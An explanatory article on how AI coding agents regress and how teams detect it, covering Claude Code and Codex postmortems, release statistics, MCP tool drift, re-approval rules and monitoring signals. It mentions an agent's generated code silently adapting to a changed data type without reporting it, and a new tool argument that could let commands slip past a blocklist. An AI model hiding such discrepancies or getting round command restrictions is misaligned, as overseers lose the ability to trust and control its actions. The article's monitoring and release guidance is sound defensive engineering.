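Anthropic added the instruction to write less when it launched Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately. The figure is a rough estimate because Anthropic does not report how many tasks that evaluation contained or how the others came out.

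#### Why the causes were hard to find

The first two changes overlapped in time but affected different groups of users. On 1 April, a user might have had the lower effort setting, the memory bug, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had left a session idle. Anthropic restored the default effort setting on 7 April, but the memory bug still affected some users. Six days after the bug fix, the new instruction caused another drop in quality.

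Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments then made the memory bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Each change reached users for a different reason. Tests had detected the loss from lower effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The memory bug passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but some customers routinely returned to such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, counted 11 open sessions and estimated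 spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. The instruction to write less passed because the first set of evaluations was too narrow.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines in the prompt. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of the one for testing new features. Changes that might come at the expense of quality will be released gradually, with a waiting period for problems to appear. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, since Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had that context.

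OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex, half a year earlier. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small causes and no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. More sessions were using compaction, in which the agent replaces a long conversation with a summary, and performance fell with each compaction. A bug in token selection could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Other possible causes turned out to be harmless, including two months of prompt changes and two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions. OpenAI also moved its staff to the same setup as its customers.

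### Why small losses go unnoticed

A loss of 3% is hard to see even in a deliberate comparison. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and an update lowers this to 87%. On live traffic, each customer's task goes to only one version, so a team can't pair the results as it can in a test. With a 5% rate of false alarms and 80% power, the number of tasks needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.87 \times 0.13)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

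With 200 tasks in each group, the team would detect the drop only about 16% of the time.

Sending a small share of traffic to the new version limits the harm but makes the comparison slower. The table shows how long the comparison would take if the shop handled 1,000 refunds a day.

| Share on the new version | Fall from 90% to 87% | Fall from 90% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 days | 3 hours |
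| 5% | 3 weeks | 20 hours |
| 1% | 14 weeks | 4 days |

A small release is therefore good at catching severe failures but not slight ones. The estimates also assume that the team knows whether each refund was correct. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, live monitoring usually lacks a known right answer to grade against, so someone has to check a sample.

As in a paired test, a small average loss can hide a large one in a few cases. If a bug affects a tenth of sessions and lowers their success rate from 90% to 60%, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 87%. Detecting that overall drop takes about 1,770 sessions in each group. Comparing only the affected sessions takes about 30 in each group, which a team can collect from about 300 sessions of all kinds. A team looking for a bug like the one in Claude Code would therefore do better to compare resumed sessions separately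 than to wait for the average to change. The subgroups should be few and chosen beforehand, because a team that checks 20 of them can expect about one false alarm.

### A procedure for releasing a change

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a recommendation to release agents in stages and set the criteria for rolling back in advance. The evidence for such procedures comes from companies' experience, not from controlled comparisons. The steps for the refund agent could be as follows.

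1. Record the versions. The prompt, settings, tool contracts, memory rules, scaffold and model together form one numbered release, so that every run can be traced to the exact combination behind it. If possible, the team should change one part per release.
2. Rerun the tests that the change could affect. A new refund tool calls for tests in which the agent chooses between tools. A prompt edit can affect anything, so it calls for the full set on every model in use. Anthropic recommends a regression suite, a set of tasks that the agent should pass nearly 100% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* groups its tests by type of risk and found losses that overall scores missed.
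3. Run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act. It receives real requests, but software intercepts its refunds. Staff then review the cases in which the two versions disagree.
4. Release it to a small share of customers, often called a canary release. The trial has to last long enough to include rare situations, such as a customer who replies a day later.
5. Compare the versions against limits set beforehand, then widen the release or withdraw it.
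6. Keep the old version ready. This includes its tools and settings, since an older tool can bring back an older default, as in the GitHub example.
7. Turn each incident into a test. After the Claude Code bug, a useful test would resume a session after a simulated idle hour and check over several turns that the recent reasoning is still there.

A team should not block an update because of one failed run. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes checks of single actions, such as whether a coding agent ran the tests before reporting that it had finished. It recommends running these checks in batches and tracking the pass rate over time. Such a check shows what went wrong more directly than a drop in a benchmark score.

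For the third step, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes an agent's decisions:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here $g$ is the type of outcome for a request $x$, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to a person. If the two versions differ on 40 of 500 saved requests, $D$ is 8%. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, so the team should also compare two runs of the old version on the same requests. The measure can't detect a wrong refund amount if both versions pay.

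Going back to an earlier version of the agent is easier when it takes only a configuration change, but each switch that allows this adds another combination to test. OpenAI's team removed over 60 such switches from Codex to simplify its investigation, and was removing 80 more. After going back, the shop may still have to correct mistaken refunds and delete false notes from the agent's memory.

### Tools that change under the same version number

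The shop controls its own releases but not its suppliers', and a fixed version number protects it less than it appears to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded the answers of 59 read-only tools on 16 public MCP servers, then sent the same requests 11 times over 11 weeks. The recorded server versions never changed, but the answers of seven tools drifted beyond the variation they had shown at the start.

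| Tools | What changed | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weather tools | Forecasts and readings | New data, as expected |
| 1 documentation recommender | Its answers moved further from the original ones, until the difference reached the maximum at 55 days | The online service behind the tool |
| 3 file and reference tools | The wording of error messages | A reinstall that brought in a different version of a supporting library |

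The reinstalled servers had the same version numbers as before, but their software accepted a range of library versions. Recording and pinning the version of every supporting library would probably have prevented those three changes. It would not have affected the other four, because they came from services that run elsewhere.

The study shows that tools change without a new version number, but not how often this breaks an agent. New error wording may do no harm, and the 16 servers were not a random sample. Not every difference comes from the tool, either. One server began to list an extra folder because somebody had renamed a path on the researchers' computer, so they left that change out of the count. Sixteen tools also gave varying answers from the start. Counting every difference as drift would have flagged 12 tools after one day, though only four of them had drifted.

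Replaying fixed requests is still useful because task scores can miss wrong data. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark scored every task as a success. Comparing the tools' answers with recorded ones before use cut the number of affected tasks to nine and took up to 512 requests per check. The check missed the changes in two of the tools. The shop could do the same on a smaller scale by looking up a few test orders every morning and comparing the replies with recorded ones.

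According to API Evangelist (2026), version numbers in the MCP registry identify a server's listing, not its individual tools or their descriptions. A supplier can mark a whole listing as outdated, but not an individual tool within it.

#### When an approved tool gains new inputs

An update can also let an agent do more than its owner approved. In one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, a tool gained an optional argument that selects which program interprets each command. All old calls still worked, so a compatibility check would have passed. But a rule that blocks certain commands may not work in a different interpreter.

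In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined whether software that uses MCP tools asks for approval again after such a change. They studied eight products by running them or by reading their code or documentation. They found that six did not ask again, but could not determine whether the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, did. The documentation for those two did not mention such a check.

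They then counted how many approvals different rules would require, using 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. The counts cover tools that existed both before and after an update.

| Rule | New approvals | What gets through without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when anything in the contract changes | 2,004 | Changed behaviour under the same contract |
| Ask when the inputs change | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
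| Ask when old calls might fail | 617 | Changed behaviour, and 412 tools that accept more than before |
| Ask when permissions may grow | 645 | Changed behaviour, new descriptions, and stricter inputs that may break old calls |

Staying on one version requires no new approvals until the team upgrades, but it delays fixes and can't hold an online service still.

Asking for approval only when permissions may grow is a good use of people's attention. This rule requires 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule and catches all 412 widened tools. But by default, it treats any new argument as a possible new permission, even one that only limits the length of a list. Ameur and colleagues confirmed that at least 76 updates gave the agent meaningful new power, such as a new destination for data. Many of the 645 approval requests may therefore be unnecessary, and people who receive too many may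 approve them without reading.

The rule is less suited to reliability because it ignores new tool descriptions, which can mislead an agent. It is better to pin versions where possible, rerun the agent's tests automatically after any change to a tool's contract, and ask a person only when permissions may grow. The tool's actual answers still need testing, because they can change while the contract stays the same.

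### What to log and which signals to watch

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses equipment alarms in Amazon warehouses by comparing measurements with limits. One data source silently began to return decimals instead of percentages, so 75 became 0.75. Both are valid numbers, and a rule that reacts to anything above 50 would have stopped reacting. A second agent, which reviews the first agent's logs in batches, detected the shift in values.

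This worked because fixed programs collected the measurements and recorded their version, inputs and outputs on every call. The team had let the model write new code for each alarm, but that code varied from run to run and could hide such problems. When one field had a different type in production than in testing, the model's code adapted without reporting the difference, while the fixed program stopped with an error that showed where the problem was.

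*AURA* describes a more visible failure, in which the database of categories that its agents used to sort user sessions was wiped. The prompt strictly limited which categories the model could choose, so it put every session into one of two categories until the team restored the list. The mix of answers would have revealed the fault even if no single answer looked wrong.

For the refund agent, each run's log should contain:

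- the release number, the model version and its settings
- the tool contracts as the model saw them, with every call and result
- the identifiers of the documents and memory notes it read
- retries, approvals and handovers to people
- the cost, the number of steps and the final state of the payment records.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends recording several of the same items but lists secrets in logs as a risk. The shop should therefore mask card numbers and limit who can read the logs.

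Several signals can show trouble before customers complain.

| Signal | What a change may mean | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Retries and errors for each tool | A tool or its contract has changed | A new model makes different mistakes |
| Cost and steps in the most expensive 1% of runs | The agent is looping or has lost information | A few unusually hard cases |
| Corrections by staff or customers | The agent's results have become worse | Reviewers have become stricter |
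| Handovers to people | A rise may mean missing information, and a fall may mean that the agent no longer notices problems | A different mix of requests |
| Share of each outcome | A data source or rule has changed | A faulty batch of kettles |

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses several of these. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in a user's project after a set time. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies, since a user who pastes in an error message is probably unhappy with the result. The shop could similarly track how many of the agent's refunds go two weeks without staff changing them.

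Cursor sorts tool errors by cause and calculates a normal error rate for each tool and model. Errors of unknown cause count as bugs and trigger an alert when they pass a fixed limit. Expected errors, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist, trigger an alert only when they rise well above the normal rate. Heule and Katz also compare versions of the scaffold on live traffic. In one trial, a more expensive model for summarising conversations made almost no difference to quality, so they didn't adopt it.

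A change in how an agent works can also be a sign of a problem. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, but the shift is consistent with the causes Anthropic found. A team can track such a shift without knowing whether each answer was right.

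User complaints alone are an unreliable way to detect failures. Anthropic notes that users give little feedback, report mostly severe problems and rarely explain them. An agent that works overnight may have no user watching, so its mistakes can affect several later jobs before anyone notices.

Alerts should go to a person who can stop the agent or restore the previous release. Some companies may let a second agent make the repair, but Hochstein (2026) warns in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that the second agent could make a complex incident worse before anyone is called in.
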